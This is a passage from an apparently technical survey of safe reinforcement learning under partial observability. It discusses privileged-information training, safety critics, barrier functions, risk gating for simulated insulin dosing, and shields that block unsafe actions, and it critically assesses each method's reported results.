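- On most tasks, the policy ended within the limit and earned a reward comparable to that of LAMBDA, an earlier method for camera images. It earned more than LAMBDA on two of the simpler navigation tasks.
- On the harder Point Goal task, it needed about 40% more experience than LAMBDA to reach the same reward, but kept improving after that.
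- With a four-legged robot called Doggo, it earned much more reward than the other methods but slightly exceeded the limit. Tripling the learning rate of the multiplier made it much safer and reduced the reward.
- On Point Push, the policy was safe but hardly learned the task.

They also found that, on the harder Point Goal task, a policy that acted on the latent state got more reward than one that acted on a short window of recent images and actions. Both were safe at the end. This is direct evidence, though from a single task, that the learned memory was more useful than a window.

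Hogewind and colleagues attribute the failure on Point Push to the box, which blocks the camera while the robot pushes it. The robot must then rely on its memory of where the goal and the hazards are. Agents with other sensors did much better on this task.

Later results suggest that the camera was only part of the problem. In *PIGDreamer*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on the successor benchmark's version of Point Push. The agent saw only camera images when it acted, and it earned a reward of 15.6 at a cost of 0.4. If the two versions are similar enough, the images contained the necessary information, and Safe SLAC failed to extract or remember it.

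### Extra information during training

PIGDreamer learned to make better use of its images because it also trained on the simulator's true state, including the position of every hazard. The designer can use this privileged information during training even if the deployed robot will not have it. Huang and colleagues give it to some parts of the agent but not others.

| Part of the agent | What it receives in training | When deployed |
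|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world model | Camera images, and a training target that also reflects the true state | Runs on camera images alone |
| Privileged world model | The true state | Switched off |
| Reward and cost predictors | Information from both camera images and the true state | Switched off |
| Reward and cost critics | Latent states of both world models | Switched off |
| Actor (the policy) | Latent state of the ordinary world model | Runs on the same input |

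The actor and the critics learn from imagined sequences of 15 steps. At each step, the actor chooses an action from the ordinary latent state, and both world models predict what follows. The predictors then estimate the reward and cost, and the critics evaluate the action using information that the actor doesn't have. The actor never receives the true state, so it cannot learn to depend on it.

The critics need the ordinary latent state as well as the true state, because future violations depend on what the robot does next, which depends on what it remembers. In a hazardous run, a robot that has heard the hum will probably turn away and one that has not will drive on, even though the laboratory is in the same state.

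The privileged information also reaches the actor through an additional network, which computes a richer latent state from both the image and the true state during training. The loss pulls the ordinary latent state and the richer one towards each other, so the ordinary model learns to extract whatever its images reveal about the true state. Simpler methods reconstruct the true state directly from the ordinary latent state. Huang and colleagues argue that this works badly when the true state contains too much that the images do not show.

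### The formal argument for a privileged critic

Huang and colleagues support this design with a theorem. Let $V^*(s)$ be the best total reward from state $s$ for an agent that sees the state, and $V^*_{\text{obs}}(b)$ the best total for an agent that has only the belief $b$. Then

$$\sum_s b(s)\, V^*(s) \;\ge\; V^*_{\text{obs}}(b).$$

The agent on the left can choose a different action in each state, while the agent on the right must choose one action for all the states it cannot tell apart. For the delivery robot with no microphone and a penalty of 50 per violation, the left side is $0.1 \times 6 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9.6$. The right side is 6, because the shortcut is worth only 5 on average.

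Huang and colleagues conclude from this that a critic with access to the state leads to better policies, and that agents without privileged information underestimate risk. The inequality does not show either. The figure of 9.6 is for a robot that sees the laboratory when it chooses, and the deployed robot cannot reach it. As for risk, a given policy has the same expected cost whether or not the critic sees the state. If the robot always takes the shortcut, a critic that sees the laboratory predicts one violation in a tenth of the runs and none in the others, while a critic that does not see it predicts 0.1 in every run, which gives the same average.

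The better argument is that a privileged critic's values are easier to learn. It can learn the values 1 and 0 from a few runs, whereas the other critic has to average many noisy results to arrive at 0.1. Huang and colleagues make a related point about complexity. When the state is fully visible, the optimal value function needs one number per state, but an exact value function over beliefs may need many more pieces at every planning step. With two actions and two observations, the number of pieces can grow from 2 to 8, then 128, then 32,768 in four steps.

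### PIGDreamer against its baselines

SafeDreamer is similar to PIGDreamer but doesn't use privileged information, so comparing the two shows what that information adds. Huang and colleagues tested both agents, along with three other ways of using privileged information, on three tasks from the Guard benchmark, where an ant-like or humanoid robot has to reach goals and avoid hazards.

| Method | Use of privileged information | Average reward | Average cost |
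|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDreamer | None | 4.52 | 4.24 |
| PIGDreamer | Critics, predictors and a richer latent state | 10.68 | 4.59 |
| Scaffolder | Critics, predictors and an extra actor that explores | 3.38 | 4.67 |
| Informed-Dreamer | Reconstruction from the ordinary latent state | 3.27 | 4.43 |
| Distillation | A teacher that sees the state, copied by the student | 1.08 | 11.87 |

In a comparison with SafeDreamer, PIGDreamer's extra information made its agents more capable but not safer. They earned 136% more reward, with a slightly higher cost and 28% more training time. Almost two thirds of the improvement in reward came from one task, where the reward rose from 2.54 to 14.18. On the humanoid task, PIGDreamer still had a cost of 10.56, about the same as SafeDreamer's 10.80.

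The other three methods did worse than SafeDreamer, so privileged information can do harm if the method uses it badly. Distillation had by far the highest cost, as expected from the imitation gap. On Safety-Gymnasium, however, both Scaffolder and Informed-Dreamer outperformed SafeDreamer.

Huang and colleagues also tested PIGDreamer with parts removed. Without the pull towards the richer latent state, the agent did only marginally better than one with no privileged information, even though its critics still received the true state. Most of the benefit evidently came from training the ordinary world model to extract the relevant information from its images, rather than from the critics, which the theorem is about.

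The safety results on Safety-Gymnasium are less consistent than the rewards. PIGDreamer was trained with a cost limit of 2. Its reported cost on the task with a car and a goal is 0.9 in one comparison and 4.2 in another. On Point Button, where some of the objects move, the reported costs are 2.0 and 12.5. Even the higher costs are well below the usual limit of 25, but both exceed 2, so the results do not show that the agent reliably meets the limit it was trained with.

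### What extra training information cannot supply

Point Button was also the task where PIGDreamer failed to improve on SafeDreamer. To find out why, Huang and colleagues trained an agent that received the privileged information both in training and when acting. It did no better, so the missing information was not holding the agents back on that task. On other tasks, if an agent improves a lot when it sees the true state at deployment, and training aids fail to close the gap, its sensors are probably the problem.

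No training method can close all of that gap. The deployed agent computes its latent state $z$ from its history $h$, so for any safety label $Y$ the mutual information satisfies

$$I(Y; z) \le I(Y; h).$$

Better training can bring the left side closer to the right side, but raising the right side requires different observations. Both sides are zero for the delivery robot without a microphone, so its best reward under the 5% budget stays at 8 even if the critic receives every measurement during training. Privileged training can still help when the best action does not depend on the hidden state, as in the wax experiment.

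In the gridworld, an agent that used its full history perfectly would earn 3.43, and one that saw its position would earn 4.16 at almost the same constraint cost. Memory cannot recover that difference of 0.73. PIGDreamer's privileged data include the robot's speed and the positions of the hazards. A network can learn to work out the speed from successive images, but the deployed robot can remember a hazard behind it only if the camera once faced that hazard.

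## Predicting violations before they happen

A safety critic is a learned function that estimates the chance of a future violation after a given action. The delivery robot can check this estimate before it moves. A Lagrange multiplier does not indicate whether a particular action is dangerous, because it penalizes a violation equally in every situation.

### The recursion behind a safety critic

The only feedback a safety critic needs is a binary failure signal. Let $I(s)$ be 1 if state $s$ is a failure, such as a fall, and 0 otherwise, and suppose that a failure ends the run. If the robot has already failed, its risk is 1. If it has not, its risk is the average risk of whatever comes next. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, write this with a discount factor $\gamma$:

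$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = I(s) + (1 - I(s))\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action the policy takes there. The learner cannot compute the average, so after each recorded step it moves its estimate towards the right-hand side evaluated at the $s'$ and $a'$ that occurred. A failure first raises the estimate for the action just before it, and later passes over the data raise the estimates for earlier actions.

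A classifier that predicts only whether the next step will violate the constraint is simpler to train, but its warning can come too late for any action to prevent the violation, as when a speeding car is one metre from a wall.

The discount lowers the estimate for distant failures. A failure that is certain to happen in $k$ steps gets an estimate of $\gamma^k$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ a certain crash 30 steps away gets an estimate of only 4%. If the robot refuses actions with an estimate above 5%, it reacts to that crash only from 28 steps away, which is too late for a vehicle that needs 40 steps to stop. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it would react from 298 steps away. *Assured RL* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) proves that without a discount the recursion gives the exact probability of ever violating the constraint, as long as the run ends at the first violation. But the undiscounted recursion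 can have several solutions, and a learner may converge to a wrong one.

The estimate also depends on what the robot does afterwards. Early in training, the robot acts almost at random, so even a careful action often precedes a fall. A critic trained on those runs would rate nearly every action as dangerous. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on recent runs in which it already blocks the riskiest actions.

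### Practising where failure is tolerable

SQRL has two phases. In the first, the robot learns an easier task in a setting where failures are acceptable, such as a simulator. It tries actions with an estimated risk just below a set limit, because these give the critic, which estimates risk, the most information about where the danger starts. In the second phase, the robot learns a harder task. It samples several actions from its policy, discards those with an estimated risk above the limit and picks from the rest. If none is left, it takes the least risky one, which in practice usually steadies the robot and earns little reward for the rest of the episode.

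Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL on three simulated tasks.

- An agent had to reach a goal by a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by a long way round. It fell in 1% of cases while learning the second task.
- A four-legged robot practised at 0.3 metres per second and then had to learn to run at 0.4. It fell around 5% of the time, and the same learner without a safety critic fell about three times as often.
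- A five-fingered hand had to turn a cube further than in practice. It dropped the cube less often than with any other method, but the learner without a critic turned the cube better.

The risk limit also controlled how cautious the agent was. In the first task, the agent walked around the pits at a limit of 0.05 and crossed between them at 0.2. The designer has to choose both this limit and the discount during the first phase, since trying out values on the real task would be unsafe.

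Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the risk stays below the limit throughout the second phase, under assumptions they don't make for the experiments. They assume that the critic is exact and that a safe action always exists. They also assume that any action that can lead straight to a failure does so with a probability above the limit, which excludes small risks. Finally, they assume that the practice runs cover every state and action of the harder task. This last assumption is probably the hardest to meet, because the critic isn't trained on hazards that never occurred in the practice runs.

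### Overestimating the risk

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, drop the practice phase. Their robot learns the task and the critic together from a binary failure signal, so at first the critic has little data and its errors are large. They bias it towards caution by adding a term to the training loss:

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \text{data}}\,[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\,[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - \text{target}\big)^2\Big]$$

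The second part is the ordinary recursion. The first part pushes the estimated risk up for actions the current policy favours and down for actions that are common in the data. If the critic keeps a separate entry for each action, the loss is lowest at

$$Q(s,a) = \text{target} + \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\text{share of } a \text{ in the data}} - 1\right).$$

Suppose the delivery robot took the shortcut in 10% of its recorded runs and its policy now takes it in 30%. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the estimated risk of the shortcut rises by 0.2, from 0.1 to 0.3, while the estimate for the detour falls by 0.02. The critic therefore overestimates the average risk of the policy's next action, though not the risk of every action, and the overestimate is largest for actions with little data.

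The robot compares this estimate with a limit, which is $(1-\gamma)$ times the permitted failure rate minus the failure rate in the last round of training, or $(1-\gamma)(\text{permitted rate} - \text{last rate})$. If 3% of episodes may fail and 1% did, the limit is 0.0002 for $\gamma = 0.99$. If more than 3% failed, the limit is negative, and the robot takes the action with the lowest estimate among up to 100 sampled actions.

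This cut the rate of failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, with comparable or better rewards. The simulated tasks included steering through a maze of traps, pushing a block with a robot arm and walking on four legs. Constrained policy optimisation and a critic built from several networks also got close to zero failures eventually, but they took longer. For the walking task, Bharadhwaj and colleagues started every other method, and possibly their own, from a controller that could already stand. They say their approach would fail without such help if the task were hard enough.

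### Ruling out violations with certainty

A designer who wants no violations at all does not need to know how likely each one is, only whether it is possible. In *Assured RL*, the critic is replaced by a barrier function, which takes only the values zero and minus infinity. Zero means that some way of continuing from here will never cause damage. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* develops the idea with a damage bit $D$ and the recursion

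$$B(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log(1 - D) + \max_{a'} B(s',a')\big].$$

The logarithm is 0 if there was no damage and minus infinity if there was. Any positive probability times minus infinity is minus infinity, so one damage report permanently rules out an action. The maximum is over the actions in the next state, so if all of them are ruled out, any action that can lead to that state is ruled out too.

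The reward does not appear in the recursion. The total value of a policy is its ordinary value plus its barrier, so the robot can learn the barrier separately and keep it when the task changes. In one experiment, a simulated robot learned the barrier for a square room with an obstacle from two million episodes of random driving. It then learned to reach a goal, and succeeded in all 100 test runs at every stage the paper reports. An ordinary learner reached the goal in about half of its test runs after both 20,000 and 50,000 episodes. The comparison doesn't count the two million episodes of random driving, most of which presumably ended in a collision.

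The paper also limits how often the learner tries an unsafe action, whether or not damage follows. This count is called exposure, and its expected value is at most

$$(L+1)\,\frac{|S||A|}{\rho}\,\log\big(|S||A|+1\big).$$

$|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $\rho$ is the smallest nonzero transition probability, and $L$ is the longest delay before the damage from an unsafe action appears. With 49 states, four actions, $\rho = 0.1$ and a delay of two steps, the bound is about 31,000 unsafe attempts. The paper calls the bound loose. More importantly, the bound is finite and does not grow with the length of training. It also does not depend on how precisely the learner must estimate rewards, although greater precision usually requires more data. The proof assumes that the learner can test any action in any state on demand, which is realistic in a simulator but rarely elsewhere.

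A guarantee can also allow a few violations and still hold in every run. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) limits damage to $\Delta$ units in each run. In the paper's example, going left earns one point and does one unit of damage, and going right ends the run. With $\Delta = 5$, the best policy goes left exactly five times. A policy that only has to average 5 units of damage can go left with probability 5/6 each time, but a third of its runs then exceed 5 units. To stay within the limit in every run, the agent must count the damage so far, so it has to read the violation signal while it acts.

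### When the recursion calls everything unsafe

With no discount and only the values 0 (safe) and 1 (unsafe), the recursion for the best possible behaviour becomes

$$b(s,a) = I(s) + (1 - I(s)) \min_{a'} b(s',a').$$

Setting $b = 1$ everywhere solves this equation. Every action then counts as unsafe because every action after it does, and no observation contradicts this. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024) prove in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator* that this is the only useless solution in environments without randomness. Every other solution identifies a region that the agent cannot enter from outside but can stay in safely forever if it starts there.

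A table that starts with every action marked safe avoids the useless solution of marking every action unsafe, because only real damage can change a mark. A neural network can still reach that solution, since training on one action also shifts the estimates for others. If the network wrongly marks every action in some state as unsafe, the recursion passes the error back to the action that led there. A step without a failure does not correct the error, because the target for that step is the network's own estimate for the next state. A discount removes the useless solution but causes the network to underrate distant failures.

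Castellano and colleagues instead add data known to be safe, such as a pendulum balanced nearly upright, and retrain the network until its labels agree with each other. On a simulated pendulum that had to stay above the horizontal, this method failed less often in training than an earlier safety critic and was almost perfectly safe afterwards, even though it received only the failure bit and the earlier critic received the distance to the failure region at every step. The earlier critic was perfectly safe only with strict limits that left it few actions to choose from.

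### What a hidden state does to a critic

All these methods assume that the agent sees the full state. When part of it is hidden, a critic can learn only the average risk given what the agent observes. For the delivery robot's shortcut, that average is 0.10 in every run if the robot has no microphone. With a microphone, it is 0.308 after a hum and 0.027 in silence. The table shows what happens if the robot takes the shortcut whenever the estimated risk is within a limit.

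| Limit on estimated risk | No microphone: reward | Violations | With microphone: reward | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 | 0% | 6 | 0% |
| 0.05 | 6 | 0% | 8.96 | 2% |
| 0.20 | 10 | 10% | 8.96 | 2% |
| 0.40 | 10 | 10% | 10 | 10% |

Without the microphone, any limit either forbids all shortcuts or allows them all. Deliberate overestimation only changes the point at which the robot switches between these two cases.

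With or without the microphone, a limit of 0.05 on each decision gives the same result as a 5% budget applied along every history.

Under partial observability, the barrier function does worse. Without the microphone, the robot spoils its first measurement after ten shortcuts on average and never takes the shortcut again. With the microphone, it takes about three trips or fewer to rule out the shortcut when it hears a hum. But shortcuts taken in silence can also do harm, and after 37 of them on average, the robot rules those out too. With or without the microphone, it ends up at 6 points, the same as under zero tolerance.

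*Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* gives a more forgiving test for choices whose consequences do not depend on earlier ones, such as whether to take the shortcut. The designer sets a risk limit, say 5%, and a clearly acceptable level, say 3%. Each spoiled measurement then adds $\ln(0.05/0.03) = 0.51$ to a running score, and each harmless trip subtracts $\ln(0.97/0.95) = 0.02$. The robot gives up the action if the score reaches 3.0, and the chance of wrongly giving up an acceptable action is at most 5%. The robot without a microphone would abandon the shortcut after roughly 100 trips, ten of which spoil a measurement. If the robot with a microphone keeps separate scores for trips with and without a hum, it stops taking the shortcut after a hum once it has made about 23 such trips, seven of them harmful. It most likely never stops taking the shortcut when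 there is no hum.

### Risk gating

A critic for a partially observed environment needs some form of memory. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the critic a short window of recent observations and actions instead of a belief state. The main application is insulin dosing for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The controller reads a glucose sensor every three minutes but has no data on when the patient eats, and insulin takes time to act. Its window covers eight readings, or 24 minutes. From this window it computes the current glucose level, the trend, the last dose and an estimate of the insulin still active in the body.

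The controller then chooses a dose in four steps.

1. It estimates the near-term risk $\rho$ of each possible dose.
2. Five reward critics estimate the long-term value of each dose. The highest of the five estimates is $Q^+$ and the lowest is $Q^-$.
3. It combines them into one value, $Q^{\text{gate}} = (1-\rho)\,Q^+ + \rho\,Q^-$.
4. It removes every dose with a risk above 0.25 and gives the remaining dose with the highest combined value. If no dose remains, it gives the one with the lowest risk.

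If the five estimates for a dose range from 4 to 12 and its risk is 0.2, the combined value is $0.8 \times 12 + 0.2 \times 4 = 10.4$. A second dose with estimates from 10 to 11 and a risk of 0.05 has a combined value of 10.95, so the controller chooses it even though its highest estimate is lower.

The formula adds only limited caution. The hard filter has already removed every dose with a risk above 0.25, so the lowest estimate gets at most a quarter of the weight unless no dose passes the filter. The gate also has no effect when the five critics agree, however high the risk, because $Q^+$ and $Q^-$ are then equal. In those cases, the only protection comes from the filter and a training penalty that subtracts a multiple of $\rho$ from the reward.

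### The glucose study

Using ten virtual patients, Liu and colleagues trained each controller for one simulated month and tested it for the next 14 days. The target range is 70 to 180 milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood. The comparison included a PID controller, ordinary PPO, a safety-oriented version of PPO, and a planner that tracks a belief over the hidden state.

| Patients | Controller | Time in range | Time below 70 | Time above 180 | Runtime |
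|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | Risk gating | 82.0% | 4.2% | 13.8% | 144 s |
| | PID | 80.4% | 9.7% | 10.0% | 81 s |
| | PPO | 77.3% | 2.2% | 20.5% | 83 s |
| | Safe-PPO | 76.0% | 1.9% | 22.1% | 77 s |
| | Belief planning | 74.4% | 11.6% | 14.0% | 1,351 s |
| Adolescents | Risk gating | 71.6% | 11.2% | 17.2% | 136 s |
| | PID | 66.6% | 20.3% | 13.1% | 78 s |
| | PPO | 65.7% | 13.8% | 20.5% | 77 s |
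| | Safe-PPO | 66.3% | 13.3% | 20.4% | 74 s |
| | Belief planning | 56.9% | 10.0% | 33.1% | 1,346 s |

Risk gating kept both groups in range for longer than any other controller, but others were better at avoiding low glucose, the violation in the paper's formal analysis. Adults spent about an hour a day below 70 under risk gating and less than half an hour under Safe-PPO. Even ordinary PPO, which has no safety method, did better than risk gating on this measure. Adolescents had slightly less low glucose under belief planning than under risk gating, but they spent a third of the time above 180. PID had the least high glucose in both groups. Time in range varied widely between patients, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points among the adults, so risk gating's lead of 1.6 points over PID is weak evidence of an advantage.

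Risk gating is much faster than belief planning, taking 4 milliseconds per decision instead of 62, but this matters little for dosing because the controller has three minutes to decide.

It is also unclear how much of the result comes from the gate. A rule-based teacher chose the doses early in training, and hand-written rules withheld insulin whenever glucose was clearly low or falling. Liu and colleagues varied the window length, the risk limit, the number of critics and the size of the penalty, but report no run without the teacher or the rules. Raising the risk limit could substantially increase the time glucose spent below 70, so the gate evidently contributes to the result.

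Predicted risk has a correlation of 0.998 with "actual" risk, which is the output of the controller's own risk formula once the next glucose response is known. The correlation shows that the controller predicts its own measure of danger well, but not whether that measure captures the danger to a patient. Liu and colleagues point out that it is not an independent clinical label.

Their theory has a similar gap. It assumes that old observations lose their influence exponentially fast, as does the guarantee for window policies in constrained POMDPs. It also assumes that with enough data, the risk estimated from the window approaches the risk given the full history. This second assumption is false for the delivery robot once the lamp at the entrance has dropped out of its window, because the estimate stays at 0.10 while the full history would give 0 or 1. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a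 short window and a risk estimate cannot in general replace a belief.

### Risk gating in navigation

Liu and colleagues also tested the method on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

| Method | Point Goal: reward | Cost | Point Circle: reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk gating | 5.4 | 36.9 | 10.9 | 106.5 |
| PPO | 11.4 | 109.9 | 25.2 | 278.5 |
| PPOLag | 8.1 | 90.3 | 23.1 | 264.6 |
| CPO | −0.1 | 25.7 | 4.2 | 61.3 |
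| PCPO (a variant of CPO) | −0.7 | 5.7 | 3.1 | 51.7 |
| Belief planning | −0.7 | 101.5 | 9.5 | 237.2 |

Risk gating had the highest reward per unit of cost on both tasks, although PPO earned more reward and CPO and PCPO had lower costs. Risk gating also exceeded the usual cost limit of 25 on both tasks, by a factor of four on Point Circle. The ratio of reward to cost doesn't show this, because it stays the same when both rise in proportion, however high the cost gets.

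The baselines also look weak. On Point Goal, PPOLag earned a reward of 8.1 at a cost of 90.3 here, far worse than the 21.8 and 22.0 in Belouadah and colleagues' comparison. Shorter training or poor tuning could explain the difference. The navigation results therefore support the claim that the method runs on a second kind of problem more strongly than the claim that it beats the standard algorithms.

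### Learning about violations without committing them

The main objection to safety critics is that they need violations to learn from. Bharadhwaj and colleagues concede that an agent learning purely online from a binary failure signal must fail a few times. When they set the permitted failure rate to zero, their agents still failed quite often at first, and failed less often only after about 500 episodes.

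One response is to limit the total number of failures. Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that if the permitted failure rate shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, the number of failures grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so a hundred times as much training brings ten times as many failures. The barrier function has a stronger guarantee because its expected exposure stops growing. Both results help when a single failure is tolerable, but they help little if the first failure kills someone.

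Another reply is to get the violations from somewhere else. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest simulators, slow-moving robots and records of past accidents, while SABRE queries a labeller about actions before the agent takes them. The problem then becomes coverage, because accident records omit accidents that nobody noticed and simulators omit hazards that their designers didn't think to include. The data must also come from sensors that match the robot's. If the records don't show whether the laboratory was humming, a critic trained on them will put every shortcut at 0.10, even in a robot with a microphone.

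Hand-written rules, like those in the glucose controller, need no examples of violations, but someone has to know the danger in advance. They are much better suited to low blood sugar, which medicine understands well, than to a hazard nobody has described.

When a good critic blocks an action, the robot also stops collecting data on it, so an estimate that was too high may never come down. With the barrier function, a single false damage report blocks the action permanently. If a technician wrongly blames the robot after 1% of harmless detours, the barrier will rule out the detour as well after about 100 of them, leaving the robot with no permitted route.

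## Blocking unsafe actions while the true state is uncertain

A safety critic can predict violations only after training on examples of them. A designer who knows in advance what can happen in an environment can instead build a shield, a component that blocks dangerous actions from the first run. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer et al., 2024) describes two ways to use one. A pre-shield removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses, while a post-shield checks the chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe. Under partial observability, either kind has to identify unsafe actions without access to the true state.

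### Tracking which states are possible

Carr and colleagues base this judgement on the belief support, the set of hidden states that the history has not ruled out. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the support $B$ becomes

$$B' = \{\, s' : O(o \mid s', a) > 0 \ \text{ and } \ T(s' \mid s, a) > 0 \ \text{ for some } s \in B \,\}.$$

This is the ordinary belief update with every probability reduced to "possible" or "impossible". For example, in the corridor of four squares, the robot is in the last square with probability 0.736 after two moves east, but its belief support still contains all three blank squares.

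A support is winning if some policy starting from it reaches a goal state with probability one and a bad state with probability zero. The shield permits an action only if every observation that could follow leads to a winning support.

The designer computes the winning supports before training. With $n$ states there are $2^n - 1$ supports, so even the smallest environment in the experiments of Carr and colleagues, with 37 states, has about 137 billion. But *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) proves that every smaller support inside a winning one is also winning, because a plan that is safe in all ten squares where the robot might be is also safe if only three of them are possible. Carr and colleagues used that paper's method, which relies on a satisfiability solver (a program that searches for a way to meet a list of logical conditions), and computed each shield in 2 to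 167 seconds. If the solver finds only some of the winning supports, the shield is stricter than necessary but just as safe.

*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) calls a set of winning supports productive if, from each of them, some finite path reaches the goal without leaving the set. The definition includes the goal because a shield that only avoids bad states can lead the agent to a point where the shield has to block every action. The shield does not force the agent to follow such a path, so an agent can obey it and still move in circles. An agent is guaranteed to reach the goal only if it keeps trying every permitted action.

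### Why the shield needs the graph but not the probabilities

Any positive probability of harm breaks the requirement, so a risk of one in a million counts the same as a risk of 30%. The designer therefore has to know which transitions and observations are possible, but not how likely they are. Two buildings with the same possible transitions and observations can share a shield, even if measurements are common in one and rare in the other.

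The shield's list of possible transitions must be complete. If the shield only has to avoid bad states, including transitions that never happen just makes it more cautious. If it also has to keep the goal within reach, the list must be exactly right, because an invented transition could add a route to the goal that does not exist.

For the delivery robot, neither a hum nor silence removes the hazard from the belief support, so the shield blocks the shortcut in every run and the robot earns 6 points from the detour.

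If the designer forgets that the microphone can miss a hum, the shield treats silence as proof that the laboratory is idle. It then permits the shortcut in every silent run, and the robot spoils a measurement in 2% of all runs. If the designer leaves the laboratory out of the model, this rate can rise to 10%. Reports of the damage would not correct either mistake, because this kind of shield does not use the violation signal. For this shield, harm is defined only by the designer's list of bad states.

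A shield that tracks the support can make gathering information worthwhile. Suppose the robot can give up 1 point to check a lamp that is lit exactly when a measurement is under way. If the lamp is off, the support shrinks to {no measurement} and the shield permits the shortcut. A robot that always checks earns 9 points in the 90% of runs where the lamp is off and 5 in the rest, for an average of 8.6. It still has to learn from its rewards that checking is worthwhile.

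### Shields in six small environments

Carr and colleagues tested shields in six grid environments. In Obstacle, the agent crosses a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it started or how far each move takes it. In Refuel, a rover with noisy readings of its position and battery level must reach the opposite corner without running out of energy. In Avoid and Evade, the agent must get past other robots. In Intercept, it must catch a robot before it escapes, and in Rocks, it must tell valuable rocks from dangerous ones.

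The main comparison uses REINFORCE, a learning algorithm that makes the actions taken in high-reward episodes more likely. Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes, with at most one violation per episode. The table gives averages over the six environments.

| Training | Violations during training | Violations afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
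| Shield removed gradually after 1,000 episodes | 27 | 5 |

Agents without a shield broke the rule in 63% of their training episodes. Shielded agents never broke it, as the theory guarantees when the list of possible transitions is correct.

An agent that trains behind a shield never receives the penalty for a blocked action, so it has little reason to avoid that action once the shield is gone. When the shield was removed suddenly, the agent committed violations in about 47% of the remaining 4,000 episodes. Carr and colleagues also removed the shield gradually, applying it with a probability that fell from 1 to 0. The agent then received occasional penalties while it was still mostly protected, and could learn which actions to avoid. A shield could therefore be used temporarily, for instance if it turns out to be too strict, but only where a few violations are tolerable.

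Shields often sped up learning too. In Obstacle, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With a shield, it reached the exit after about 47 steps, so it collected the reward for finishing before it had learned anything.

The benefit was small in Evade, where random behaviour reached the goal in about 1% of episodes without a shield and 8% with one. The collisions the shield prevented were very unlikely, so preventing them hardly changed the average reward. In Refuel, the shield lowered the reward when episodes were short. An unshielded rover often reached the goal in under 13 steps by risking running out of fuel, while the shield sent the rover back to recharge whenever that could happen.

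### Why knowing the possible states is not enough

Giving the belief support to an ordinary learner as an extra input would be simpler than using a shield. Carr and colleagues found that this helped agents learn but did not make exploration safe, because the support summarises the past and does not show what an action will lead to. In their example, a light switch is harmless unless there is a gas leak. An agent that knows a leak is possible still has to learn what the switch does during one.

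Even telling an agent which actions a shield would allow was of limited use. In Obstacle, an unshielded agent that received this list along with its observation and belief support did far worse than a shielded agent that received only the observation. The unshielded agent could ignore the list, and had to learn from crashes that it mattered.

A second reason is that a learner may accept a known risk in exchange for reward. At one point in Obstacle, an agent trained with a deep Q-network valued a move south at 784, more than any other move. South was good from some of its possible positions and dangerous from others. The agent went south twice and hit a trap, for a penalty of 1,000. The network had learned about the danger, since it valued south at −456 when the support contained only the dangerous positions. The agent was maximising expected reward, which meant weighing the danger against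 the likely gain, and a shield removes that choice.

### A shield made of past mistakes

Often nobody can list the possible transitions in advance. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) let the agent build its shield from experience. Whenever an action is catastrophic, the agent stores the state and the action in a table, and the shield blocks that pair from then on, so the agent should make each mistake only once.

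The method assumes that states are discrete, that the table fits in memory, and that the agent receives a correct safety label for every action it takes. The last assumption is the hardest to meet, because the harmful action may come long before the damage. Shperberg and colleagues suggest that a simulator or experts could trace an accident back to the last moment when it was avoidable, as experts do for aviation accidents.

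The test environment, LavaGrid, is a grid where reaching the goal earns 10 points and stepping into lava loses 1,000. Lava is absent from about 94% of episodes, but it can be laid out in about $2 \times 10^{25}$ ways. The agent cannot see the lava, but it receives a code for the current layout. All the very rare layouts share one code.

With a single agent, only this method converged quickly to the best policy. Ordinary PPO mostly learned to stand still, probably because it kept repeating heavily penalized mistakes until any movement looked bad. A method designed to avoid the worst outcomes also stood still, and so had even fewer accidents. All the other methods repeated at least one mistake within the first 200 episodes. Ten agents sharing one table reached the best policy about ten times as fast as ten agents with separate tables.

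The agent can identify the hazards present from the layout code, so a stored mistake applies only in layouts with the same lava. The delivery robot has no such code, so its table blocks the shortcut in every run, with or without a microphone, as the barrier function did. Shperberg and colleagues note that a table never blocks a safe action if the labels are right, but this guarantee also requires the agent to distinguish the states the labels refer to.

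A neural network could replace the table and generalise to mistakes the agent has not made yet, but it could also block safe actions or allow a mistake the agent has already made. A follow-up by Shperberg, Liu and colleagues (2022), *A Rule-based Shield*, accumulates rules instead of single cases. Like the table, the rules can still apply when the agent moves to a new task, since what is dangerous often does not depend on the goal.

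### A shield that adapts to friction and mass

An agent can sometimes see where everything is without knowing how it will move. For example, a patch of floor may be slippery, or a load may be heavier than usual. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) studies simulated robots in settings where gravity, friction, mass, damping and inertia change between episodes and the agent cannot measure them directly.

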